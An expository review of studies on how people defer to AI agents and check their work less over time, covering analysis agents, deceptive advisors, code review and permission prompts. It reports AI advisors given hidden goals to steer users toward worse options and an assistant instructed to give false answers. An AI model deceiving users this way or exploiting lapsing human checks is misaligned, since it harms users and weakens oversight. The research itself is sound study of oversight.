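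This counts in the agents' favour, since research is better if its results don't depend on the politics of whoever commissions it. But it also means that differences in users' beliefs may add little variety to the methods an agent uses. If 100 analysts defer to the same agent, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 100 people who worked independently.

### The weaker effect on the recommendation

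The study also randomly assigned which final recommendation the agent favoured. According to 新智元, 54% of participants recommended extending the service when the agent favoured extending it, and 36% did when it favoured discontinuing it. Herdagdelen and colleagues put the effect at 17 percentage points, with p = 0.069, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. With only 50 participants, the result is compatible with both no effect and an effect twice as large.

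They also tested whether the agent's lean led people to recommend a policy that did not fit their own estimate. The estimated effect was 23 points, again not statistically significant (p = 0.110).

People therefore seem to have been more independent on the decision that mattered most to the board. The researchers attribute this to how little judgement remained by then, since the board's threshold largely determined the recommendation once an analyst had an estimate of 5% or 1%. On this account, the agent influenced the recommendation mainly through the four earlier choices.

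An exploratory analysis supports this. The agent's leans on the four analytical choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This is good evidence that the earlier leans mattered, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the analysis used at most 50 recommendations and the researchers had not planned it as a main test. The evidence that the agent settled most of the analysis is stronger than the evidence that it settled the recommendation.

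The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, according to KIberblick. Registering in advance stops researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result. The delay makes little difference to the main finding, because even if all 17 used the agent and followed it every time, the other 33 must have followed it in about 79% of their choices. The delay would matter more for results close to the threshold of significance, but the researchers do not report those as significant.

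### An honest case for one side

The agent rarely told participants why a competent analyst might choose the other option. The researchers, quoted by KIberblick, attribute the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option". In 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

These analysts were persuaded the way experts normally are, by honest reasons from a capable colleague. But good reasons for one option do not show that it is better than the other. If the coin had landed differently, the agent would have given them good reasons for the opposite choice, and most of them would apparently have accepted those too.

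The objection is stronger when little depends on the choice. If two methods give nearly the same estimate, an analyst can reasonably take the agent's suggestion and move on. Here, though, the choices could reverse the recommendation. The board would have benefited from learning that the answer depended on what it meant by productivity, which was partly a question about its own goals. An analyst who heard only one side was less likely to tell the board this.

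Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a trial of neutral and dishonest AI advisors. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues asked 233 people to rate options in financial and emotional decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one option designed to be best and three worse ones. Two of the three advisors had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option, and they multiplied the odds that people would prefer a worse option by roughly five to eight. In the financial decisions, 87% and 79% of people still called these two advisors helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral advisor.

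A careful user could in principle have caught those advisors, for example by discovering that a recommended product did not exist. The farm analysts had no such error to find, and they could have checked every fact the agent gave them and still seen only half of the argument.

### Analysts who worked without the agent

Of the 61 analysts the researchers recruited, 11 chose to work without AI. 新智元 reports that reviewers who did not know which analysts had used AI found serious errors of method or coding in six of the 11 analyses done without AI, but in only three of the 50 done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it.

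The difference in errors is unlikely to be due to chance. If the nine faulty analyses had been scattered at random among the 61 people, six or more would have fallen in the group of 11 less than once in 1,000 times. But people chose whether to use AI, and those who declined may have differed in skill or motivation, so the comparison cannot show how many errors the agent prevented.

It does suggest why deferral is easy to overlook. The analysts with the agent made fewer serious errors, which can be checked against a right answer. A manager who tracked only errors would conclude, perhaps correctly, that the agent had improved the work, but would not notice that it had also made most of the judgement calls. Without AI, the analysts would make those calls themselves, but they might also produce more invalid results.

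### Who owns the conclusion?

After the task, participants explained why they had chosen one option over the other, without being able to look back at their conversations with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, but 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half (52%) rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

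Participants outside the 15% were not necessarily hiding the agent's role, nor had they necessarily forgotten it. The question asked for reasons, and an analyst might repeat an argument from a textbook without naming the textbook. Some participants may also have known the arguments already, although that is a poor explanation for nearly identical wording. The 52% were not necessarily wrong either. They were rating the recommendation, which the agent had directly influenced least, and they had done the work of reaching it.

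The written explanations would still mislead readers about how the analysts reached their choices. The biologist Stephen Turner similarly argues in *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Participants' confidence was no better a guide. On a scale from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (willing to stake their professional reputation), those who had followed every lean averaged 71 and the others averaged 73.

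People also misjudge what influenced them when no AI is involved. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the listed price influenced them as much as it did the students. The students admitted this, while the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

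This is an example of anchoring, in which the first figure or proposal people hear pulls their later judgements towards it. Something similar may have happened to the farm analysts, but the agent gave them arguments as well as a starting point. The trial cannot separate the effects of the two, and the researchers leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along.

### When a judgement call hides a mistake

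Delegating a judgement call can also lead to a plain error. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals, including designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists, who thought aloud while working with an AI agent. The task came from a hiring test that gave applicants several days to work without AI. Participants had 30 minutes and used GitHub Copilot running on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

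Participants had to build a prototype to predict which employees would leave a company. The instructions pointed out that the data did not record who had left, so participants needed a substitute. Choosing one is a judgement call, but some choices produce misleading accuracy. If the agent labels people "likely to leave" because they work late and attend few meetings, then trains a model to predict that label from working hours and meetings, the model will score over 90% by reproducing the agent's rule, without learning anything about who leaves.

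Data scientists call this label leakage. The agent made this mistake by default when the researchers gave it the whole task in a single prompt. Of the 20 participants, 15 produced a trained model, and 11 of those 15 handed in work that contained the mistake.

The participants who handed more of the work to the agent got further with the task, but their solutions were more often invalid. Those who stayed more involved understood the work better but finished less of it. Experts more often broke the problem into parts, questioned assumptions and directed the agent. Ma and colleagues call their findings a source of hypotheses, since a study of 20 people cannot show that delegating caused the invalid solutions. The 30-minute limit probably made it harder to work carefully and still finish, which an expert might have managed with several days.

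People who trusted the agent more felt more confident, engaged and satisfied, and found the task less demanding, but reviewers did not rate their work more highly. People's stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they remained, so a survey of attitudes would have poorly predicted who would hand over the important decisions.

This need not conflict with the farm trial, in which only three of the 50 analysts with an agent made serious errors, because an agent can reduce errors overall and still make some that only an involved user would catch. The farm trial compared people with and without an agent, while Ma and colleagues compared people who all had one but used it in different ways. Their participants also had a wider range of expertise, and the researchers deliberately chose a task that the agent would get wrong on its own.

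### Before or after a person's own analysis

In 77% of decisions in the farm trial, the agent stated its position before the participant had taken one. KIberblick notes that many participants probably had no opinion yet, so the agent often didn't have to change their minds.

A rough calculation suggests that taking a side first helped modestly. People who had done so followed the agent 60% of the time when it disagreed with them and kept their view 94% of the time when it agreed. If agreement and disagreement were equally common, they ended up on the agent's side in 77% of cases, compared with about 88% for everyone else. But nobody assigned these people to take a side first. They may have been more knowledgeable or more stubborn to begin with, so even this modest difference could overstate the benefit.

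Controlled experiments on the timing of AI suggestions come from usability evaluation, in which specialists observe people using a product and work out where they run into trouble. This involves sensemaking on a small scale, since a user who pauses on a payment page might be confused by a form or might be looking for her bank card. Emily Kuang, Minghao Li and colleagues studied AI assistants for this work in 2024, and Wang and Kuang (2026) summarise the results in *Beyond One User and One Model*. When the AI offered suggestions proactively, it triggered confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports an idea one already has. For example, an evaluator who has just read that the form is confusing may interpret a pause as confusion. When suggestions came after the evaluators' own analysis, they usefully validated that analysis and increased trust.

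These experiments predate current agents, and Wang and Kuang acknowledge that the experiments were not limited to language models. The farm trial used a much newer system but did not vary when the agent spoke. It is therefore uncertain how much late suggestions would reduce deferral to an agent that can argue fluently for its view.

The increase in trust may not be justified, because people may treat agreement as a sign of quality, as in the experiments on advisors. If an evaluator and the AI have both overlooked the same problem, a matching list will increase her trust without giving her good reason for it. Late suggestions may therefore protect her analysis but make her trust less well calibrated.

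Early suggestions carry a further risk in teams. Researchers who analyse interviews together usually propose themes, disagree about what passages mean, and revise their shared account. Wang and Kuang worry that a polished theme from an AI could end this process before it has properly begun. In research on disability, for example, the theme might group quite different experiences under one heading, and the team might never discuss the differences. If one member accepts such a theme without examining it, the others may build on it without knowing where it came from. Wang and Kuang also report that AI can create tension when its interpretation conflicts with human expertise, and that whoever controls the AI may dominate the discussion.

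In 2025, Tanisha Jowsey and colleagues, writing on behalf of more than 400 qualitative researchers, rejected the use of generative AI in every phase of reflexive analysis, an approach in which researchers treat their own perspective as part of the interpretation. They argued that making meaning requires a human point of view, which a statistical model cannot supply. Stefano De Paoli replied in 2026 that their argument confuses replacing researchers with assisting them. He thinks AI can help researchers ask better questions as long as a researcher remains in charge.

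The farm trial suggests that being in charge is a weaker safeguard than De Paoli's reply assumes. Participants could overrule the agent at any point, and the coin still determined most of their choices. But they were estimating a number, and nobody has shown that people defer as much when they interpret interviews. Wang and Kuang take a middle position, in which AI organises what a team sees and people interpret it. They question whether this division can hold, since an AI that decides which disagreements a team discusses may already be interpreting the data.

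## Why people check less as work goes on

Being able to overrule an AI system protects people only if they look at what it has done, and many look less closely as work goes on. In the charity example, the employee might recalculate the AI's first few totals by hand, glance over the next dozen and accept the rest unread. Her behaviour would look the same to an observer whether she had learned that the totals are reliable or had stopped paying attention.

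### Four causes

The most reassuring explanation is that people check less because their trust is warranted. If the employee has checked enough totals and found them correct, she has good reason to expect the next one to be right, and another check would probably waste her time.

Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated prompt or warning. If an agent has asked a user for permission 30 times and every request was harmless, the user may click "approve" on the next one before reading it or judging whether it is safe.

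Fatigue can also make people check less, even when they still have doubts. At the end of a long afternoon, someone may suspect that a total is wrong but be too tired to check it.

She may also lose confidence in her own work or give up on it sooner than she used to. Checking a total requires doing part of the sum herself, so either change will lead her to check less, even if she trusts the AI no more than before. Lee and Moray's finding that reliance tends to follow trust minus self-confidence is consistent with this.

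| Cause | Where checking should fall | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted trust | On kinds of work the AI has done well | An error, or an unfamiliar kind of work |
| Habituation | On prompts that look alike, harmful or not | A prompt that looks different |
| Fatigue | On everything, including other people's work | Rest |
| Lost confidence or persistence | On checks that involve doing the work unaided | Practice without the AI |

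These predictions follow from the definitions, and several causes can act at once. Some signs are also ambiguous. Habituation, like fatigue, can fade overnight, so more careful checking in the morning does not prove that the person was tired the day before.

Planted errors would be more informative. Researchers could hide equally obvious mistakes in the AI's work and in a colleague's, early and late in the day. If the person checking missed more of both as the day went on, fatigue would be the likely cause. If she missed more only in the AI's work, trust or habituation would be more likely. The researchers could then tell her there was a mistake and ask her to find it, to see whether she still could. None of the studies below went this far, but some give evidence against one cause or another.

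### How long a record justifies fewer checks

If a check takes the employee two minutes and catches 80% of errors, and she loses an hour to each error she misses, then checking saves her time as long as more than one in 24 totals is wrong.

If exactly one in 24 were wrong, each check would find an error one time in 30. She would get ten clean checks in a row about 71% of the time, so that run is weak evidence that she can stop. She would get 90 in a row only about 5% of the time, so she needs roughly 90 clean checks to be fairly sure from the record alone that she can stop. If she would lose ten hours to a missed error, she needs about 900.

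A person may have other grounds for confidence in an AI, such as a colleague's long experience with the same system, and could then reasonably stop checking sooner. But people who cut back after a handful of good results usually can't justify it by those results alone, except where mistakes do little harm. Once they stop checking, they also can't tell whether the AI has become worse.

### Watching the video or asking the AI

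Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, observed a reasonable decline in checking and the harm it caused. They gave 917 people three rounds of questions about short or long online videos on the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the *Titan* submersible. Some people had only the videos, while others could also ask an AI assistant that had processed the videos. For one group, the assistant tried to answer correctly in the first two rounds, then followed instructions to give plausible false answers in the third.

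The published counts show how often people watched the part of the video that contained the answer.

| Group | Videos | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Short | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| No AI | Long | 73% | 72% | 70% |
| Helpful AI | Short | 63% | 52% | 45% |
| Helpful AI | Long | 43% | 37% | 30% |
| AI that deceived in round 3 | Short | 60% | 49% | 51% |
| AI that deceived in round 3 | Long | 44% | 34% | 36% |

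*Share of answers for which people had watched the relevant part of the video*

Fatigue alone explains little of the drop in checking. People without AI watched almost as much in the last round as in the first, while people with the helpful AI watched 13 to 18 percentage points less. Fatigue may still matter more when people have an easier option.

Warranted trust explains more of the drop in checking, at least at first. The assistant's accuracy in the first two rounds ranged from 84% to 97%. With its help, people who had not watched the relevant part were only 5 to 8 points less accurate than people who had. Using the assistant also saved time, so the small loss in accuracy was reasonable for many of those who stopped watching.

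The assistant's false answers stopped the rise in people's reliance on it but did not bring reliance back to its starting level. In the group that met the deceiving assistant, the share of answers that people got from the AI without opening a video rose between the first two rounds, from 31% to 43% for short videos and from 38% to 54% for long ones. When the assistant then began to deceive, the share fell to 40% and 51%. With the helpful assistant, it kept rising, to 42% and 59%.

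Some people became suspicious, but most did not. The share of answers for which people asked the AI first and then watched the relevant part rose from 9% to 16% for short videos and from 11% to 14% for long ones. When people had the deceiving assistant and answered without watching the relevant part, they were right only about 20% of the time. Their confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 throughout. There was no signal that the assistant had changed, so people could notice the change only if they kept checking or found an answer implausible.

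### A planning session

People may also check less even when the AI has no good track record to justify it. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, tested a prototype called AMBIPOM, in which a language model splits a question into steps and assigns each to one of four agents specialising in code, mathematics, web search and common sense. The user sees the plan as a diagram and can edit it or have the model merge or split steps.

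Thirteen people from one industry research lab each worked on eight questions, such as how far apart two basketball players were born. They started from plans that could contain errors, and used AMBIPOM for half the questions and a simpler version for the rest. The whole visit lasted 70 to 171 minutes. Early on, participants often recalculated numbers by hand and inspected the results of individual steps. Later they tended to accept plausible answers without checking the steps behind them.

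The researchers call this a "trust-fatigue paradox" because the average trust rating rose from 3.62 to 5.54 out of 7 while checking declined. But the first rating measured whether participants trusted information from language models to be accurate, while the second measured whether they trusted AMBIPOM's automatic merging and splitting to make appropriate changes. Someone can doubt a chatbot's facts and still trust it to combine two boxes in a diagram, so the ratings do not show that anyone's trust rose. Seven of the 13 participants also used AMBIPOM first, so they gave the second rating halfway through the visit.

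The evidence on checking is also informal, because the researchers observed the decline but did not report a count of checks. They attribute the decline to fatigue, which is plausible after two hours of correcting plans. But participants were also getting used to the tool and hurrying to finish, and they checked less when a change seemed low-risk.

The results suggest that the decline was not fully justified. Participants' final answers were right in 71% of tasks with the simpler version and 64% with AMBIPOM, so about one answer in three was wrong. The merging feature was also unreliable in a way that a single rating could not convey. In a separate test on arithmetic problems, corrected plans led to the right answer 86% of the time when the model had merged steps that ran one after the other, but never when it had merged steps that ran in parallel. Lee and See would say that trust that ignores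 this difference has low functional specificity.

### Repeat reviewers of agent-written code

The longest record of people checking less over time comes from programming. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed reviews of changes that AI agents had proposed to public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and review one another's work. A reviewer can approve a change, request corrections or only leave comments. The study covered 11,429 reviews made over seven months of 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent-written changes. It compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones.

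| | Earlier reviews | Later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Requested corrections | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Median time from proposal to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Over time, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change. Half of the reviewers had given 17 reviews or fewer, so one or two decisions could raise or lower a person's approval rate, and the 52% should not be read as the share who grew careless. By chance alone, about 40% would have moved in each direction. The gap between 52% and 28% is far too large to be chance, but the shift toward approval is more modest than the 52% suggests.

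The longer times were measured from when the agent proposed the change, so they include the time it spent waiting and may not reflect more careful reviewing. A reviewer with a growing backlog could leave a change overnight and then read it for two minutes.

Reviewers also left an average of 22% fewer comments on specific lines in the last tenth of reviews than in the first, and people whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues conclude that habituation under a growing workload fits the evidence best. They argue that reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would approve more changes but inspect them as thoroughly as before.

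That argument is weak because warranted trust is a good reason to inspect less thoroughly, as the employee's 90 clean checks show. Good code also gives a reviewer less to comment on, so if the agents had improved, the same people would have approved more and commented less.

### Could better code explain it?

The developers of the main agents updated them during those seven months. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they offer several indirect comparisons.

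In the same projects, monthly approval of agent-written changes rose from 31% in January to 42% in July, while approval of human-written changes fell from 38% in January to 29% in June. General fatigue or generally lower standards should have affected both, so neither is likely to be the main cause. But we would also expect this pattern if the agents were getting better.

The researchers then tested whether approval followed the date or the reviewer's experience. When they modelled each reviewer separately, approval rose with experience for 65% of reviewers and with the date for only 46%. If a software update had improved the code for everyone, the date should have mattered more. But the two are hard to separate in one person's record because they advance together. Experience could also improve the code itself, since reviewers who assign work to an agent may learn which tasks suit it and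 how to describe them.

The typical change did not get smaller, so later changes were probably not much simpler to review. People who reviewed several agents also became more approving of three of them, Copilot, Devin and Codex, by 9 to 10 points each. This makes it less likely that an improvement in one agent explains the rise in approval, though an improvement in all three could still explain it.

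An approval rate cannot explain why people check less, because very different changes over time can produce the same rate.

| | Sound changes approved | Flawed changes approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early reviews | 45 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 53 |
| Later, if the code is better | 60 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 64 |
| Later, if her standard is lower | 50 of 60 | 14 of 40 | 64 |
| Later, if her judgement is sharper | 58 of 60 | 6 of 40 | 64 |

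Her approval rate rises from 53% to 64% in all three cases, but the number of flawed changes she lets through falls in two of them and nearly doubles in the third. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar problem with a study of medical diagnosis, whose accuracy figures could not show whether people had become better at telling cases apart or just more inclined to give one of the answers.

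On this evidence, better code could therefore explain some, and possibly all, of the rise in approval. To find out, researchers would need to count the flawed changes that reviewers approved, by tracing later bugs back to them or by planting defects.

### Approving actions and approving plans

Coding agents use permission prompts to ask users to approve single actions, such as running a command. They can also present a plan of their whole approach for approval before they start. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans.

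The 97% approval rate doesn't show whether users read the prompts carefully. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably safe and routine. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, a user who read everything and rejected only the harmful actions would approve 99.9%, and a user who approved everything without reading would have a similar rate. Researchers have to look at harmful actions separately to tell these users apart. Anthropic also reports that people stopped fewer harmful actions as the number of prompts grew. That fits habituation or fatigue, although users who had seen a long run of safe actions may also have had reason to look less closely. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was making a mode with automatic screening the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

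The gap between prompts and plans is smaller than it looks, because a plan covers many actions. Someone who rejects 3% of prompts, each independently of the others, will reject at least one in about 39% of 16-prompt tasks. People could therefore be equally strict about actions and plans and still produce both of Anthropic's figures. We would need to know the number of prompts in a typical task to tell how much of the gap this explains.

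Users may also find plans easier to judge than individual requests. A request to delete a folder is hard to judge for someone who does not know what the folder contains or why the agent would remove it. A plan shows how the agent has interpreted the user's goal, and she is the best judge of whether that interpretation is right. In an account of its agents, Anthropic says that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts, and that approving a plan moves their oversight to the overall strategy, where they tend to most want to use their judgement.

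But people can reject more plans without judging them well. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, people who could not edit the plans trusted flawed ones as often as correct ones. Those participants were doing tasks set by researchers, whereas users of a coding agent have their own aims. These users may reject a plan because it would build the wrong thing, or because they have just thought of something to add. They could be good at recognizing plans they don't want and still often fail to notice when a plan won't work.

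Whether it is better to review a plan or an individual action depends on what the user needs to find out. She can see from a plan whether the agent has understood her goal, but she may not be able to tell that it is about to delete the wrong folder until it names the folder. Later checks are still necessary after she approves the plan, because small error rates compound over the steps that follow.

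### Careful with code, careless with commands

A person can check one part of an agent's work carefully but not another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Among all respondents, 36% often approved connections to outside services without close review, and 21% often did the same when agents asked to read passwords or other sensitive files.

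Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully were generally not clearly more careful about its actions, which suggests that how much people check doesn't depend on one general level of trust in the agent. However, those who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were less likely to wave through four types of action, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files.

Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make people more careful. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users may hear of more problems and approve more actions, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Warranted trust does not easily explain this difference, unless the developers who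 had heard of a problem also had good reason to think their own agents were safe.

The survey also suggests that supervising agents could become tiring. Although 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload, 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding, most commonly understanding code they had not written. 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce. Some developers may therefore skip checks because they lack time, whatever they think of the agent.

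People reported their own habits at a single point in time, so these reports cannot show that anyone's checking declined. They also leave out much of what happens after users switch prompts off, which experienced users do more often.

### Giving up sooner without the AI

Using AI may also make people less willing to do the work that checking requires. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials of this with 1,222 people. One group worked through a series of problems with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the other worked without AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems. Participants could skip any problem and lost nothing for wrong answers.

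| Trial | Problems | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2 | Fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

*Average results on the three final problems*

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. To exclude people who could not do basic fractions, the researchers removed anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people in the AI group could pass this test by copying answers, so more weak solvers remained in that group. In the second trial, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before the AI appeared. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

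How people used the AI seemed to affect their results. In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%. The two groups started out about equally able, but people chose how to use the AI, so other differences could explain the result.

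Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. After seeing answers arrive in seconds, they may feel that ordinary effort takes too long. They may also lose the chance to find out what they can do unaided, and so underestimate themselves. A simpler possibility is that participants were annoyed at losing a tool that did the work for them, and their pay did not depend on the result. In the second and third trials, the comparison group also lost a sidebar, but they probably would not miss it much because it contained only solutions they had already seen or general tips.

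The trials did not measure trust or checking, so the link to checking is an inference, though a reasonable one. To verify the AI's answer to a fraction problem, a person usually has to work through at least part of the problem. Someone who skips a problem when solving it is her whole task may well skip it when she is only checking an answer. But confirming an answer is often easier than finding one, so the effect on checking could be smaller. All three trials tested people within minutes of using the AI, so they cannot show how long the effect lasts.

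### Lower skill or higher trust?

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues ask whether people who do worse after losing an AI system have changed or are only missing a useful tool. An accountant who adds more slowly without a calculator has not necessarily become worse at arithmetic. But in Liu and colleagues' trials, the comparison groups also faced the final problems without AI and did better than the people who had lost it, so the missing tool cannot be the whole explanation.

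But the comparison groups had also practised on every earlier problem, so the AI users may have missed a chance to improve rather than lost skill they already had. In the second trial, people who had mainly asked for answers scored 11 points lower on the final problems than on the easy ones they had solved beforehand, while the comparison group's score hardly changed. Lost skill, missed practice and unwillingness to try could each have contributed.

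Low skill and high trust can look the same when someone accepts a wrong answer. Suppose the charity employee accepts five totals, one of which is wrong. If a colleague tells her there is a mistake and she finds it, she had the skill but did not use it, perhaps because of trust, habituation or fatigue. If she searches carefully and still can't find it, lower trust alone would only have made her suspicious of all five totals, including the four that were right.

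Research on older kinds of automation identified both problems. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 warning that operators' skills could fade through disuse, and Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review of how people monitor automated aids less closely.

Over a long project, losing skill can also lead the employee to trust the AI more. If she gets out of practice and notices fewer of its errors, it will seem more accurate to her even though it has not improved, and she will have even less reason to practise.

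## What studies over weeks and months show

Finding out whether skills fade and trust drifts upward over a long project requires longitudinal studies, which measure the same people repeatedly over days, weeks or months. These studies are still rare, and their results seem to conflict. In a ten-month survey, people became less willing to hand work to AI. But in the records of one coding agent, experienced users let the agent act without asking for permission about twice as often as new users did.

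### Three sessions in a week

In an early experiment, Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (*Second chance for a first impression?*, 2021) had 201 people search for homes on a website in three sessions, two days apart, with two searches per session. The page showed 12 homes, and only one met all the requirements, such as a rent limit or a supermarket nearby. Participants could look through the listings themselves or ask an "intelligent system", much simpler than today's chatbots, for a suggestion. They earned a small bonus for finding the right home.

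The researchers decided in advance whether the system's advice would be right or wrong throughout each session. Eight groups of about 25 people were each given one of the eight possible orders of right and wrong sessions.

| Advice in the three sessions | Asked for advice, first and last search | Submitted the suggested home, first and last search |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right | 77%, 69% | 35%, 89% |
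| Wrong, right, right | 54%, 69% | 7%, 72% |
| Right, wrong, wrong | 62%, 54% | 44%, 21% |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | 54%, 29% | 0%, 14% |

*The last column covers only people who had asked for advice*

When the advice was always right, people asked for it no more often at the end than at the start, but they accepted it far more often. Counting only requests would have missed this growth in reliance. Some of the percentages are based on very few people. In the group that always got wrong advice, only seven people asked for it in the last search, so the 14% figure represents one person.

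People caught most of the wrong suggestions because they could open the suggested home and compare its details with the requirements, a quick check that much extended work doesn't allow. Across all sessions with wrong advice, 15% of those who asked for a suggestion submitted it, compared with 62% when the advice was right.

Participants also rated their trust after each session. Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that first impressions matter, because people who got correct advice only in the first session reported higher average trust than people who got it only in the last. But an average over three sessions is higher when the successes come early, even if their order has no lasting effect. The earlier Beta model example illustrates this. The user starts with trust of 0.60, and a failure counts three times as much as a success. With two results per session, her trust would change as follows.

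| Advice in the three sessions | After session 1 | After session 2 | After session 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, wrong | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Wrong, wrong, right | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Her trust ends at the same level either way, but its average is much higher when the right advice comes first. The evidence for a lasting first impression is therefore weaker than it looks, and other comparisons in the experiment gave it less support. Average trust did not differ significantly between people who got right advice only in the first session and those who got it only in the second, or among the three groups who got right advice in two sessions. However, groups of 25 are small enough to hide a real effect.

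Trust could also recover. When the system was wrong in the first session and right in the next two, trust rose after the second session and again after the third. The researchers suggest that people may have forgiven the early mistakes because they thought the system was learning.

Of the 255 people who took part in the first session, 203 completed all three over a few days. Another 26 never asked the system for help, and the researchers excluded their trust ratings as meaningless. The findings on trust therefore apply to people who came back and tried the system at least once.

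### Learning to expect the AI's answer

Experience with an AI can change people's own first answers as well as how they treat its advice. *The Confidence Equation* (Kyootai Lee, Wooje Cho and colleagues, Journal of Management Studies) summarises six studies in which people estimated corporate credit ratings over three sessions. Each round was a single-answer test, and participants got feedback on their own accuracy and the AI's.

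Over time, people's first estimates moved towards the AI's, and their accuracy improved. They still rarely gave up their own view. Most final answers lay between the person's first estimate and the AI's, and people who moved further towards the AI made smaller errors.

This kind of learning can mislead anyone who measures reliance by how much people change their ratings after seeing advice. Suppose the AI suggests a rating of 70 in both the first and third sessions.

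| | First estimate | Final estimate | Movement after advice | Final distance from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 50 | 56 | 6 | 14 |
| Session 3 | 64 | 66 | 2 | 4 |

In the third session, the person changes her estimate less after seeing the AI's advice, although her final answer is much closer to the AI's. If she has learned to predict its advice, the AI has already influenced her first estimate.

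She may instead have learned about credit ratings. Feedback would make her judgments more accurate, and therefore closer to those of any accurate AI, even if she never saw its advice. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by giving another group feedback without advice.

In some rounds, participants also saw the previous year's credit score. They were much more likely to follow the AI when its recommendation was close to that score, and tended to return to their own judgement when the two conflicted. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence that the recommendation is accurate if the AI based it partly on that score.

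### Ten months of surveys

Surveys can follow many more people for longer, but they record what people say they would do. For *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction*, researchers at the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien in Tübingen, Germany, surveyed a panel of Americans six times, two months apart, from late 2024 to mid-2025. They aimed to trace how trust, people's belief in their own abilities and their willingness to use AI develop together.

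*From Creepiness to Delegation* (Ehrhardt) reports that 1,007 people answered the first in a series of surveys and 434 answered the last. They rated how useful and how creepy they found their favourite AI and how much they trusted it, and said whether they would let AI systems make decisions. *Handing over the Pen?* (Luther and Kimmerle) analyses answers to the first survey's questions about eight writing tasks, some personal and some professional. People who saw AI as trustworthy or human-like were more willing to delegate writing to it. Seeing AI as intelligent did not predict willingness once the analysis controlled for such views.

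An abstract from the podcast network WRKdefined describes a study that matches this panel, with six waves over ten months and more than 1,000 Americans. Participants became less willing to delegate tasks to AI or share information with it. The decline was pronounced for personal tasks, but willingness to delegate professional writing stayed fairly stable.

The abstract attributes the decline to calibration rather than habituation. But researchers can't tell whether falling willingness reflects better calibration unless they also know how well the AI would have done the tasks. Someone who stops using AI for a wedding speech may have found its drafts poor, or may feel the speech should be her own work even if the AI would write a better one.

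Attrition, the loss of participants during a study, is another difficulty. Only 43% of the original panel answered the last survey, even though IWM's *AI Trends Wave5 Survey* promised increasing pay and a $10 bonus for completing all six waves.

Losses this large can create a trend or hide one. Suppose people rate their willingness to delegate from 1 to 4, and the average in the first survey is 2.5.

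- **A false decline**: The people who will stay start at 2.2 and never change, while those who will leave start at 2.7. The average falls from 2.5 to 2.2 although nobody has become less willing.
- **A hidden decline**: The people who will stay start at 2.8 and fall to 2.5, while those who will leave start at 2.3. The average stays at 2.5 although everyone who remains has, on average, become less willing.

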